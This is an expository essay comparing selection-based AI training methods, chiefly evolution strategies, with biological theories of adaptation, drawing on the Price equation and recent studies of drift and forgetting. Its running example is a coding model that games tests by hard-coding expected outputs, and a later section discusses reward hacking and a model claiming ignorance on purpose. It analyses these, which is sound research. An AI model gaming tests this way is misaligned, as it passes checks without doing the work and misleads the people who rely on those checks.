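# Selection among candidates in AI training, and whether it meets the conditions for biological adaptation

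## What biologists' tests for adaptation take for granted

Several machine learning methods work by selection. A program produces many candidates, scores each one and keeps the best. The candidates may be whole models, each with its own weights (the numbers that determine how a neural network responds to an input), or single answers that one model has written to the same question. Examples are evolution strategies, population-based training, best-of-n sampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration. These methods look much like natural selection, and engineers took some of their names from biology. Biologists, however, call a trait an adaptation only if it is present because selection favoured earlier bearers for what the trait did. A trait that is present for some other reason is a byproduct. It may be tied to a trait that selection favoured, it may have been there from the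 start, or chance may have fixed it.

Suppose a company samples many solutions to each programming problem from a coding model. A verifier, meaning a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, runs every solution against a set of tests, and the company trains the model further on the solutions that pass. After some rounds, the model games the tests on many problems by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs without computing them. Was there selection for the gaming, or was it a by-product of selection for something else?

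At least four histories could have produced this model. First, a few early solutions may have hard-coded the expected outputs, passed the tests for that reason, and entered the training data, making similar solutions more likely. Second, the base model (the model before this training) may already have hard-coded outputs just as often, so that the filter changed nothing. Third, the tests may have favoured solutions that begin by reading the test file, which also helps with honest debugging, and the habit of copying from the file may have spread with the habit of reading it. Fourth, the company may have kept so few solutions per problem that which habits got through was a matter of chance. An engineer who looks only at the finished model would see the same behaviour in every case, but the repairs differ. Better tests would remove the cause in the first history but would do much less about a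 habit the base model already had.

### Adaptation and byproduct

In biology, adaptation can mean either the process by which organisms come to suit their surroundings or a trait that results from this process. Only the trait is at issue here. Lewens (2008), in *Adaptation*, starts his survey with the biologist George Williams, who in 1966 called adaptation "a special and onerous concept that should not be used unnecessarily". Williams argued that biologists should not call an effect a function if chance accounts for it. To claim a function, they need evidence of design, by which he meant a history of natural selection. Lewens illustrates the point with a screwdriver, which levers the lids off paint tins very well although nobody designed it to.

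A trait can therefore be useful without being an adaptation. *Sex and Death* (Sterelny and Griffiths, 1999) also describes the human appendix as an adaptation that is no longer useful, since people no longer need to digest cellulose.

Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued that traits can be byproducts in a 1979 paper named after the spandrels of San Marco in Venice. A spandrel is the tapering triangular surface that forms wherever a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The dome and arches make these surfaces unavoidable, though the mosaics of San Marco fill them so well that a visitor might think the architect wanted them for the purpose. Gould and Lewontin criticized biologists who find a use for a trait and infer that selection for this use produced it. In an example of theirs that Lewens quotes, male tyrannosaurs may have caressed their mates with their tiny front legs, but this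 would not explain how the legs became tiny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "pluralists" for those who count historical contingency and developmental and genetic constraints, alongside selection, as important causes of traits. Lewens cautions that someone who calls a trait a side effect without evidence is also telling a just-so story. Likewise, an engineer who calls the gaming an accident of training needs evidence as much as one who attributes it to the tests.

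Williams's talk of design is a metaphor until someone specifies what takes the designer's place. The philosopher Elliott Sober did so in 1984, with a definition that many philosophers but fewer biologists have accepted. Trait A is an adaptation for task T if and only if A became common in the population because of selection for A, and A was advantageous because it helped its bearers with T. The definition is historical because it depends on how the trait became common, regardless of what the trait does now.

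Defining an adaptation as a trait that spread by selection has some awkward consequences, which Lewens sets out. A trait that spread by luck does not qualify, even if selection has since kept it common. The appendix does qualify, though most people would call it a vestige. Lewens thinks we can deal with both cases by counting only fairly recent selection, including selection that merely maintains a trait. He also reports a more general objection, that if adaptations are products of selection by definition, the broad claim that selection explains adaptation becomes empty. He replies that the particular claims keep their content. This seems right, because it could turn out to be false that selection explains the eye, or that a certain filter, over certain rounds of training, selected for hard-coded outputs.

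Some biologists prefer a definition that leaves out history. Reeve and Sherman (1993) define an adaptation as the variant with the highest fitness among a specified set of variants in a given environment. An engineer could apply this definition without any training records by comparing the scores of different ways of answering. But it cannot be used to distinguish the coding model's four histories, because hard-coding gets the best available score in all of them when the model cannot solve a problem honestly. The historical definition is the one to use because the question about the gaming concerns the past.

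### Selection for and selection of

Sober's definition depends on the phrase "selection for", which he explained with a toy in *Force and Disposition in Evolutionary Theory* (1984). The toy is a cylinder containing balls and a stack of discs, with holes that get smaller from one disc to the next towards the bottom. The balls come in several sizes, each with its own colour, and the smallest are black. After a good shake, the smallest balls lie at the bottom. The toy selects for small balls, because their size lets them through the holes, but it does not select for black balls. There is still selection of both small balls and black balls, since they are the same balls.

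Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines "selection for" and "selection of" a trait. There is selection for a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better than they would with the alternatives present in the population. There is selection of a trait when its bearers have a higher average fitness than organisms that lack it, whatever the cause. In the toy, there is selection of colour but not selection for it.

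The philosopher Jerry Fodor, against whom Sober was writing, doubted that nature contains facts of the stronger kind. He said that when two traits always occur together, only a conscious chooser or a law of nature could settle which of them selection favours, and that biology has neither. Sober points out that Fodor accepts such a fact in the case of the toy. Fodor's version has marbles and round holes, and all the round marbles are red. Fodor grants that the machine sorts for shape, because of the way it works. Sober asks why mechanisms in the wild could not settle the matter in the same way. Whatever the answer for nature, training is like the toy in having a mechanism that settles it. A verifier that runs tests is software, and an engineer can read the code to see what lets an answer through. A verifier that is itself a neural network also has a mechanism, but it is much harder to read.

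Sober's definition of selection for a trait refers to the alternatives present, so reading the verifier is not enough to tell what it selects for. Suppose the same verifier checks solutions to an easy problem and a hard one. On the easy problem, nearly every honest solution passes, so hard-coding gives no advantage and is not selected for, even though hard-coded solutions also pass. On the hard problem, every honest attempt fails and the hard-coded solutions pass because they are hard-coded, so there is selection for gaming in the full sense. Judging whether gaming was selected for therefore requires a record of the other solutions in the batch.

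Selection can also make a trait more common without favouring it, as the toy does with the colour black. Breeders call this a correlated response, a change in an unscored trait that comes from selection on a linked trait.

### The five premises

In 1970, some years before the paper on spandrels, Lewontin set out three conditions for evolution by natural selection. Individuals in a population must differ in form, physiology and behaviour; different forms must survive and reproduce at different rates; and fitness must be heritable, meaning that parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) that requiring heritable fitness is a mistake. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller,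 even if height no longer affects fitness by then. Offspring must inherit the trait itself, which is all that Lewontin's later versions require.

His conditions tell a biologist when a population will change. Whether a given trait is an adaptation, and whether selection could have built it, are further matters. The philosopher Karen Neander's contrast between cumulative selection and a sieve bears on the building, and Sober's definition on the status of the trait. None of these writers proposed the following list as a whole, but each item on it comes from one of them, with "candidate" in place of "individual":

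1. Variation: the candidates differ in the trait.
2. Differential retention: candidates with different forms of the trait differ in how often the process keeps or copies them.
3. Heredity: what comes after a retained candidate resembles it in the trait.
4. Accumulation over rounds: new variation arises among the products of earlier selection, so that later changes build on earlier ones.
5. Selection for the trait itself: the trait causes the difference in retention, and is not merely found together with the cause.

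The listed conditions do not require variation to be random. Godfrey-Smith explicitly says that natural selection can act on variation that already leans towards useful forms, though selection may then explain less of the outcome. This matters for language models because their answers are not random guesses. The conditions also do not require nature to do the selecting. Godfrey-Smith regards the distinction between natural and artificial selection as unimportant to biological theory, so a process can still qualify if a company wrote the filter.

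Given the other conditions, heredity requires only that parent and offspring be more alike than individuals drawn at random from the two generations, not that they be copies.

Candidates can differ in success by accident, so differential retention alone does not establish selection. Drift is change that results from chance in sampling or copying rather than from any difference in score that the trait produces. To distinguish selection from drift, many philosophers understand fitness as a propensity, a tendency that actual results may or may not match. In *Evolution and Natural Selection*, a chapter of his textbook on the philosophy of biology, Godfrey-Smith gives the example of an organism with an even chance of having ten offspring or none. Its expected number of offspring is five, though it will never have exactly five. He is a little suspicious of the distinction between selection and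 drift, since the events that biologists call accidental have ordinary physical causes, and he would accept a biologist who speaks only of realised fitness, the number of offspring an organism actually has. The distinction is easier to maintain in software, because an engineer can repeat a selection step with different random draws and see which results recur.

Accumulation has caused the most argument. The geneticist Hugo de Vries wrote at the start of the twentieth century that natural selection is only a sieve, which removes unfit forms after some other process has produced both the fit and the unfit. If so, selection explains why some forms are common and others rare, but never why a form exists. A sieve in this strict sense filters a fixed stock of candidates and generates no new variation from the survivors. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses Neander's example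 of beads falling through a cylinder whose meshes get finer from top to bottom. The last mesh alone would give the same result, so the stages do not build on one another, even though the beads appear to undergo selection repeatedly.

De Vries overlooked that selection changes the stock from which new variation comes. Neander's argument, as Lewens retells it, uses three genetic plans. P3 yields a fully working eye, P2 a slightly worse one and P1 a worse one still. Almost the whole population has P1, and a few individuals have P2. As selection makes P2 common, there are more individuals in which one mutation could produce P3, so P3 is more likely to arise somewhere in the population. The chance for any particular one of those individuals stays the same, so selection may explain why P3 arose without explaining why it arose in one individual rather than another. Godfrey-Smith concludes that the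 metaphor of a filter leaves out half of the process, because selection amplifies some forms as well as removing others, and the amplifying is the creative part. He notes that Empedocles and Lucretius imagined monsters appearing and perishing, but only once, at the beginning of the world. Their theories could not explain new structures because no second round of variation worked on the survivors.

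A search that keeps its partial gains can be far faster than one that starts over on every try. Arthur calculates the difference for a puzzle that Richard Dawkins made famous, a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each and one correct phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take about 10^25 years on average to find the phrase, but only about ten minutes if each correct letter can be fixed in place when it comes up. In general, if p is the chance of a match at one position and L is the number of positions, the random search takes about 1/p^L tries, and the search that keeps its gains takes at most about L/p. Adding candidates per round hardly helps the random search, because N parallel searchers only divide the waiting time by N. A billion random searchers with a billion tries each could expect to match a sequence of only about twelve letters.

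These numbers are for blind guessing, so they do not carry over directly to a model that has already learned a great deal about what good answers look like. But they show why it matters whether a method repeats selection. One large round and many small rounds are different processes, even with the same number of candidates.

Not every adaptation needs accumulation. Lewens imagines a population of flightless foxes in which one fox is born with a complete pair of working wings, catches more chickens than the others and leaves winged descendants until wings are common. By Sober's definition the wings are an adaptation for flying, although selection never shaped them. A more realistic case is the black and white moths that birds pick off tree trunks, which Lloyd, in *Adaptation*, describes as selection without any engineering. The proportions of the two forms change, but no new kind of moth appears.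 She still allows that the dominance of black moths is an adaptation in the sense of a product of selection. Gould and the palaeontologist Elisabeth Vrba kept the word for traits that selection built for their present function, so the foxes' wings would not count. The disagreement is partly verbal, and specifying the kind of adaptation can settle it. Simple adaptations need variation, differential retention, heredity and selection for the trait. Complex ones, which have many parts that one lucky change could not plausibly supply, also need accumulation. Hard-coding an expected output is simple. A base model could produce it by chance in one sample, so a single round of selection could make it common. An elaborate scheme for detecting tests and hiding the detection would be much harder to explain without repeated rounds of selection.

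Heredity is the most awkward of the requirements for adaptation. Godfrey-Smith describes a population in which individuals of type B die of a disease more often than those of type A, and nobody reproduces. The share of A rises because A resists the disease. He reports arguments on both sides of whether this is evolution by natural selection, and finds it largely right to say that culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient by itself. If he is right, a trait that has only survived a filter is not an adaptation until the survivors pass it on.

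### Darwinian by degrees

Godfrey-Smith treats being Darwinian as a matter of degree, whereas each premise so far has been something that holds or fails. For him, a population is more or less Darwinian depending on heritability, the smoothness of the fitness landscape, how far success depends on intrinsic traits, and competition. He treats reproduction as a matter of degree too. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2009) discusses aspen groves whose trunks share one root system, lichens made of a fungus and an alga, and other cases in which nobody can say exactly where growth stops and reproduction starts. He concludes that biology contains many reproduction-like processes with no sharp border around them.

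Heritability can be high or low, and it can also counteract selection. If tall parents have slightly more offspring than short ones, but the offspring of tall parents tend to be a little shorter than their parents, the two effects may cancel out and leave the population's average height unchanged.

A fitness landscape assigns a fitness to every possible form, with neighbouring forms one small change apart. On a smooth landscape, small changes in form make small differences to fitness, and selection can climb step by step. Lewens points out that Neander's argument depends heavily on the landscape being smooth. If P3, the good eye, were a shorter mutational step from P1 than from P2, selection for P2 would make P3 less likely to appear. On a rugged landscape, a population can get stuck on a minor peak. Drift sometimes frees it by letting a less fit form replace a fitter one for a while.

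Success depends on intrinsic traits when candidates do well because of what they are like rather than where they happen to be. An answer that passes the filter because its problem was easy is like a plant that thrives because its seed fell on good soil. How the answer was written explains very little about why it passed.

Candidates compete when one's gain is another's loss. After settlers brought rabbits to Australia, fit and less fit rabbits both multiplied for a time, and one type's success came at the other's expense only once resources were scarce. In AI training, a program that keeps only the best of sixteen answers makes them compete for one place, whereas a verifier that accepts every passing answer does not.

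### The Price equation

In the 1970s George Price gave biology an equation that keeps the effect of selection apart from the effect of imperfect inheritance. It compares a group of ancestors with the group of their descendants:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the trait, expressed as a number for each ancestor, z̄ is its average over the group, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from ancestors to descendants. Relative fitness, w, is an ancestor's number of descendants divided by the average number, so w averages 1. For each ancestor, Δz is the average trait value of its descendants minus its own value. E is the average over all ancestors. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when ancestors with a high z tend to leave more descendants.

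Each ancestor contributes to the new average in proportion to w, and its descendants have the average value z + Δz, so the new average is E(wz) + E(w Δz). Subtracting the old average, E(z), leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz). Since E(w) is 1, the first two terms equal E(wz) − E(w)E(z), which is the covariance of w and z. The equation is an identity, so it holds whenever one can say which descendants belong to which ancestor. It assumes nothing about genes or faithful copying.

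Godfrey-Smith adapts an example from Robert Brandon in which selection and inheritance cancel exactly. Two individuals are large (z = 2) and two are small (z = 1). In one set of births that fits his description, one large parent has two large offspring, the other large parent has one small offspring, one small parent has one small offspring, and the other small parent has none. The average number of offspring is 1, so the values of w are 2, 1, 1 and 0. The covariance of w and z is 0.25, and E(w Δz) is −0.25. Large individuals reproduced more, but average size did not change in the next generation.

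The same calculation applies to the coding company. Let z be 1 for a solution that games the tests and 0 otherwise. Of a hundred solutions, ten game the tests, and the verifier accepts all ten along with ten of the other ninety. The value of w is 5 for each accepted solution and 0 for each rejected one. The covariance of w and z is 0.4, which equals the increase in the share of solutions that game the tests, from 0.1 among all solutions to 0.5 among the accepted ones. The inheritance term is zero because accepted solutions go into the training data word for word.

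However, the covariance cannot show why the gaming solutions passed. If all ten also used an unusual variable name, and no others did, the covariance for the name would also be 0.4. If the verifier had accepted twenty solutions by lottery, chance could still have produced a positive covariance. The equation measures selection of a trait based on realised success, which includes the effects of drift. It cannot establish selection for the trait, which requires that the trait caused the success.

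### Where selection enters the training of a model

Most neural network training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts one set of weights instead of comparing rival sets and discarding the worse ones. A loss function measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss changes as each weight increases, and the program moves each weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss. Arthur writes the rule as s → s − η∇L, where s is the current set of weights, L the loss, ∇L its gradient and η the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. With a single weight at 1 and a loss of (s − 3)², the gradient is −4, and a learning rate of 0.1 takes the weight to 1.4. The next step takes it to 1.72, and later steps shrink as it approaches 3. In practice the program computes each gradient from a small random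 portion of the data, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent. Arthur, whose theory does without populations, counts the procedure as cumulative selection even though it involves no rival candidates.

A large language model is usually trained in several stages and then deployed. In pretraining, gradient descent adjusts the weights until the model is good at predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Fine-tuning continues with a much smaller set of examples that developers want the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more probable. In deployment, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. The five selection methods apply at different points in this process. Evolution strategies can replace gradient descent wherever there is a score,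 since they need only the scores of altered copies of the model. Population-based training applies to an entire training run, in which several models train side by side and the program occasionally copies a better one over a worse one. Best-of-n sampling is most often used in deployment, where it picks one of several answers and leaves the weights unchanged. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the coding company's method, filters the model's own answers to produce fine-tuning examples. Expert iteration repeats search, selection and training, with each round starting from the model that the last one produced.

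The candidates are models in evolution strategies and population-based training, but answers in best-of-n sampling, rejection-sampling fine-tuning and expert iteration. Godfrey-Smith makes a similar distinction within biology and psychology. In some processes, successful variants spread by reproducing. In others, a central mechanism registers the success and produces more of the same. When an animal learns by trial and error, for example, its brain produces later movements similar to the successful one, which does not itself reproduce. Copying a model's weights is close to reproduction, and the copy resembles the original in everything, including traits that nobody scored. An answer does not reproduce, and can pass on its traits only through the policy, which is the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. A hard-coded solution in the company's training data therefore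 has descendants only if gradient descent on its text makes the model more likely to write another one like it.

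## How evolution strategies score altered copies of a model

An evolution strategy makes many slightly altered copies of a model, scores each copy, and moves the original model towards the alterations that scored well. The altered copies are the candidates, and the program discards all of them after each round. The name goes back to the German engineer Ingo Rechenberg, whose 1973 book proposed using the principles of biological evolution to optimise technical systems. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues scaled up a simplified version to train deep neural networks, which learned control tasks and games about as well as networks trained by reinforcement learning. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adapted that version to language models with billions of weights.

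### One round

Let θ be the list of all the model's weights. The program draws new random numbers in every round and uses them as follows.

1. It draws N perturbations, ε₁ to ε_N. Each is a list as long as θ, and each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. It scores each altered model, θ + σεₙ, on the task. The small number σ sets the size of the alterations. Call the score Rₙ.
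3. It standardises the scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Call the result Zₙ.
4. It multiplies each perturbation by its standardised score, averages the products, and adds the average to the weights: θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ. The learning rate α sets the length of the step.

In Qiu and colleagues' version, the altered models always write the most probable next piece of text, so every difference in score comes from the weights. The program stores the random number generator's seed for each perturbation rather than the altered model itself. It adds the perturbation to the weights, scores the result, then regenerates the same perturbation from the seed and subtracts it.

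To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a model has two weights, both starting at 0, and σ is 1. The reward equals the first weight, so the second weight has no effect on it.

| Perturbation | Score | Score × perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) |
| (0.5, −1) | 0.5 | (0.25, −0.5) |
| (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | (0.25, −0.5) |
| (−1, −0.5) | −1 | (1, 0.5) |
| Average | 0 | (0.625, 0.125) |

The scores already have a mean of 0, so standardising only divides them by their standard deviation of about 0.79. This changes the average to roughly (0.79, 0.16) without changing its direction. The first weight rises because higher values of it earned more reward. The second weight also rises, although it doesn't affect the reward, because the best candidate happened to have a high second weight. A different random draw could just as easily have lowered it, so this change is drift.

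Over many rounds, the two kinds of movement grow at different rates. With four candidates and this reward, the scored weight moves about 0.8α per round on average, always upwards. An unscored weight typically moves 0.5α, in either direction. After a hundred rounds, the scored weight has risen by about 80α, but a typical unscored weight is only about 5α from its starting point because its steps mostly cancelled. Selection therefore moves a single weight much further than drift does, but a model with a billion unscored weights drifts in all of them at once, and its total distance from the starting point, calculated by Pythagoras's theorem, is about 158,000α.

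### The slope of a smoothed reward

The step is also an estimate of a gradient, though not quite the gradient of the reward itself. Define the smoothed reward J(θ) as the average reward of all the altered models that the program could draw around θ. Its gradient is

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) · E[ε R(θ + σε)],

where E is the average over random perturbations. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, give the derivation. The candidates form a bell-shaped cloud around θ. Shifting the centre of the cloud makes candidates on one side more likely and those on the other side less likely, and the logarithm of a candidate's probability changes at the rate ε/σ. Weighting every candidate's reward by this rate gives the slope of the average reward. A round estimates the slope from N candidates. Subtracting the mean score does not alter the direction of the estimate on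 average, because the perturbations themselves average 0.

Smoothing lets the program increase a reward that has no useful gradient. Suppose a model with a single weight passes a test only if the weight is above 0. The reward is flat on both sides of 0, so gradient descent would not change the weight. But about 16 percent of the altered copies pass if the weight is at −σ, and about 18 percent pass if it is at −0.9σ. The smoothed reward therefore rises as the weight increases, and the program can estimate the slope from the copies that pass.

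Sarkar and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of rewards, the smoothing stops mattering if σ shrinks faster than 1/√d as the number of weights d grows, because the average update then converges to the ordinary gradient of the reward. In this limit, the altered models only estimate that gradient, which could be calculated by differentiation wherever it exists.

### The selection term without the survivors

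The step equals the selection term of the Price equation, the covariance of relative fitness and trait, if relative fitness is linear in score. Take a candidate's weights, θ + σεₙ, as its trait, and let its relative fitness be wₙ = 1 + (α/σ)Zₙ. These values average 1, as the equation requires, because standardised scores average 0. The covariance is then

Cov(w, θ + σε) = α · Cov(Z, ε) = α · (1/N) Σ Zₙεₙ,

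which is exactly what the program adds to θ.

In a living population, w is the number of offspring. Here w can be negative, so it cannot always be read that way. Qiu and colleagues set α to half of σ, which makes w equal to 1 + Z/2, so w is negative for any candidate more than two standard deviations below the average.

The larger difference is that no candidate survives or reproduces. Each one contributes to an average, and the next round's candidates are new random alterations of a single parent. With 30 candidates and α at half of σ, a candidate that scores one standard deviation above the mean adds a sixtieth of its perturbation to the parent, and the rest is discarded. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a model of about four billion weights this way. With their σ of 0.0015, every candidate was about 95 from its parent (σ√d), whereas the parent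 had moved only 87 after a hundred rounds. The population stays spread out around a slowly moving parent and never comes to consist of the descendants of its best members.

### Thirty candidates for billions of weights

Researchers had assumed that this kind of random search would be hopeless for large language models, because finding a useful direction among billions would take too many candidates. Qiu and colleagues used only 30 candidates per round. They say that earlier work used 10,000 or more for networks of at most a few million weights, although Sarkar and colleagues put the largest population in Salimans's experiments at 1,440. Qiu and colleagues suggest that 30 may be enough because fine-tuning needs to change a model in relatively few independent ways.

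The study's main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. The study compared evolution strategies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question, compares each answer's reward with the group's average, and uses gradients to make the better answers more likely. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies and 21.4 with the better of two GRPO settings. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1 to 14.4 percent with evolution strategies, and to at most 0.5 percent with GRPO.

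The size of this lead is doubtful. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, compared Qiu and colleagues' code with a different implementation of GRPO. On Countdown, with the same 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model, evolution strategies scored 53.0 percent and GRPO scored 56.4. Qiu and colleagues had reported 37.3 percent for evolution strategies and at most 14.8 for GRPO. GRPO's score was more than forty points higher in the later study, which suggests that the earlier baseline was weak, though Abdi and colleagues also mention possible differences in settings and evaluation.

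On mathematics tasks, at least, selection among altered models can evidently train a language model about as well as reinforcement learning can. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026), which Qiu co-wrote, describes his mathematics results as competitive with reinforcement learning. Abdi and colleagues found that, with the Qwen model, evolution strategies scored 77.4 percent against GRPO's 80.4 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 59.1 against 63.2 on the harder MATH set. Hoy and colleagues, using a newer model, found evolution strategies ahead, 74.0 to 68.8, after 300 rounds.

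### Cheaper perturbations, and what they tie together

Drawing a separate random number for every weight of every candidate requires a lot of memory traffic. Most weights are in large matrices. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds each matrix of perturbations by multiplying two thin matrices. In the simplest case, rank one, every row and every column gets one random number, and the perturbation of a weight is the product of its row's number and its column's. A matrix of 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 random numbers instead of almost 17 million. The average over many candidates can still change the matrix in ways that no single candidate does.

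Sarkar and colleagues report a hundredfold gain in training speed for billion-weight models when populations are large. They also trained a language model from scratch, storing its weights as 8-bit integers and using up to 1,048,576 candidates per round. It predicted text slightly better than a model trained by gradient descent (3.40 bits per byte against 3.58, where lower is better). The two models had different architectures, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the training method.

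A rank-one perturbation does not change each weight in a matrix independently. For the four weights where any two rows and two columns cross, three of the changes determine the fourth. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (September 2026), Kaya and Hashemi showed that the average update is therefore the gradient of the smoothed reward passed through a filter that weakens some directions more than others. The filter has no effect if the reward is a quadratic function of the weights. For other rewards, it matters for adaptation because it can lead the model to different weights than the unfiltered gradient would.

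Their expansion of the update implies that a weight can move in a consistent direction even when it has no effect on the reward. This would happen to the fourth weight if the reward were the product of only the other three. With independent perturbations, the fourth weight moves only by chance, and its average movement is zero. With rank-one perturbations, its update has a steady upward component proportional to σ². The method of generating variation links the unscored weight to the scored ones, producing what breeders call a correlated response.

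Kaya and Hashemi also constructed a reward with a strict local maximum from which rank-one updates push the model away, while rank-two updates bring it back. A trait that scores better than everything near it could therefore fail to persist. Their construction uses a σ of 1, compared with 0.001 in Qiu and colleagues' Countdown runs, and the leading distortion is proportional to σ² divided by the rank. The construction proves that the problem can occur, but it isn't evidence that it does in language models. The extra noise is small, about 0.1 percent for a matrix of width 4,096. Kaya and Hashemi's own variant keeps the same average update but scores each perturbation once, against the average of the other candidates, whereas EGGROLL scores it twice, once added and once subtracted. With equal training time, the variant did significantly better in eleven of fourteen tests on language models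 and significantly worse in none.

### Drift and the loss of earlier skills

If the two-weight example carries over to large models, their weights should move a long way in directions that don't affect the score. In January 2026, Abdi and colleagues became the first of these groups to report side effects consistent with this. After 500 rounds of training on Countdown with evolution strategies, their model's weights had moved about 1,000 times as far from the base model as they did with GRPO. Evolution strategies changed nearly all the weights, while GRPO left about 95 percent of them practically unchanged. The model's score on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell by roughly 10 percent from its best value, and it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had levelled off by about round 200. The GRPO model's HellaSwag score stayed stable. Abdi and colleagues tracked only one earlier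 skill in one model, which is weak evidence for the claim in their paper's title.

Hoy and colleagues supplied the theory in April 2026. If the reward were completely flat, the weights would take a random walk, and after T rounds the expected squared distance from the start would be

α²Td/N.

For their model and settings, this formula gives distances of 86.6 after 100 rounds and 173.2 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. The model would have travelled just as far if the scores had been shuffled among the candidates in every round. Yet its Countdown accuracy rose from 20.5 to 75.1 percent in the first 100 rounds. Only a tiny part of the movement is useful. By their formula for a linear reward, at most about eight billionths of the squared movement in one round is along the gradient.

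GRPO moved the same model's weights a distance of only 1.0 to 1.8, in a direction almost at right angles to that of evolution strategies. Even so, when Hoy and colleagues mixed the two sets of final weights in various proportions, accuracy did not collapse for any mixture. This would be expected if most of the distance lay in directions that hardly affect the trained tasks.

Drift that hardly affects the trained tasks can still harm other abilities. When Hoy and colleagues used evolution strategies to train the model on four tasks in turn, for 100 rounds each, its score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, fell from 77.5 to 73.8 percent. Under GRPO it rose to 78.3 percent. On a test of following instructions, the model gained 2.2 points with evolution strategies and lost 1.3 with GRPO. They also found that moving a model's weights in random directions lowered its scores on such tests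 in much the same way as moving them in the direction evolution strategies had taken. It is therefore fair to attribute much of the lost knowledge to drift, but how much a model forgets also depends on the direction its weights move. Over the same distance, moving in GRPO's direction did more damage, although GRPO training moved the weights a much shorter distance overall.

The formula also suggests that using more candidates would reduce drift, because the squared distance is inversely proportional to N. Drift in biology is likewise weaker in large populations. With 3,000 candidates instead of 30, and everything else equal, the model would drift a tenth as far. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues used 30 candidates, so neither group tested this.

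Hayes and colleagues reported a more favourable result for evolution strategies in August 2026, using a different measure, which was whether a model got at least one right answer in many attempts at a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning tends to raise the chance that a single answer is right, but it also makes the answers more alike, so the model can no longer solve some problems that the base model occasionally solved. Across models from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, evolution strategies generally overtook reinforcement learning once a model had more than one or two attempts. On three mathematics benchmarks, a seven-billion-weight model trained by evolution strategies lost 24 problems that the base model could solve, while one trained by reinforcement learning lost 106. The model trained by evolution strategies also gained more new problems, 84 against 52, so it did not lose fewer simply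 because it had failed to learn.

Hayes and colleagues take the 106 losses as a sign that reinforcement learning causes more forgetting. The findings are compatible, because Hayes and colleagues looked for losses in mathematics, which they had trained the models on, whereas Abdi and colleagues looked at common sense and Hoy and colleagues at general knowledge. After training on Countdown alone, Hoy and colleagues measured KL divergence, a measure of how far a model's distribution over answers has moved. Evolution strategies changed the answers to Countdown puzzles less than GRPO did (0.21 against 0.38) but generally changed the answers to other tasks more. Hayes and colleagues work in the laboratory that developed the evolution-strategies method, and for the larger models they compared their own training runs with reinforcement-learning models that other groups had published.

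### Whether the method resists reward hacking

Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Their evidence is one experiment on brevity. The reward depended only on how closely an answer's length matched that of a short correct answer. For the question "3 + 5 =", the reference answer was "8", so "9" or a stray symbol would have earned the full reward. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense when the penalty for moving away from the base model was weak or absent. A stronger penalty prevented this. Evolution strategies never produced nonsense, even without a penalty.

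The experiment had two training questions, eight test questions and four runs per setting. GRPO exploited this reward and evolution strategies did not, but the experiment is too small to support a general claim about the two methods.

Qiu and colleagues also offer a hypothesis to explain this. The program never scores the parent model, only altered copies of it, so a trick has to keep working when the weights change a little. In one dimension, a reward of 10 confined to an interval a hundredth of σ wide adds only about 0.04 to the smoothed reward at its centre, while a broad hill of height 1 adds almost 1. Smoothing therefore works against fragile tricks, but not against tricks that survive small changes to the weights.

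Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) used an evolution strategy to train models to report whether they knew the answer to a question. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, they warn that rewarding only accurate reports could lead a model to answer wrongly on purpose and always claim ignorance, a trick that would survive slight alterations to the model. They therefore also rewarded correct answers. Qiu is a co-author of this paper too, so the method's own developers do not rely on it to prevent hacking. Evolution strategies may or may not select against the coding model's trick of writing expected outputs into its solutions, depending on whether slightly altered copies of the model do the same.

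### The five premises

Candidates always vary, since each differs from every other in practically all its weights. They may not differ in a given behaviour, because small perturbations may leave it unchanged. Differential retention holds only in a weaker form. The program keeps no candidate, but candidates with different scores affect the next parent differently.

Heredity does not hold between candidates in successive rounds. All the candidates in a round have the same parent, so they resemble last round's winner more than its loser only through a slight shift that they all share. Heredity does hold from one parent to the next, since each parent is the previous one plus a small step. The method is closer to Godfrey-Smith's case of trial-and-error learning than to reproduction.

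The method is good at accumulating improvements, because each round varies weights that earlier rounds have already improved rather than filtering a fixed set of candidates. This may explain how the smallest model trained on Countdown made progress. Qiu and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning found too few correct answers to build on, while perturbing the weights could produce a slightly better model to continue the search from.

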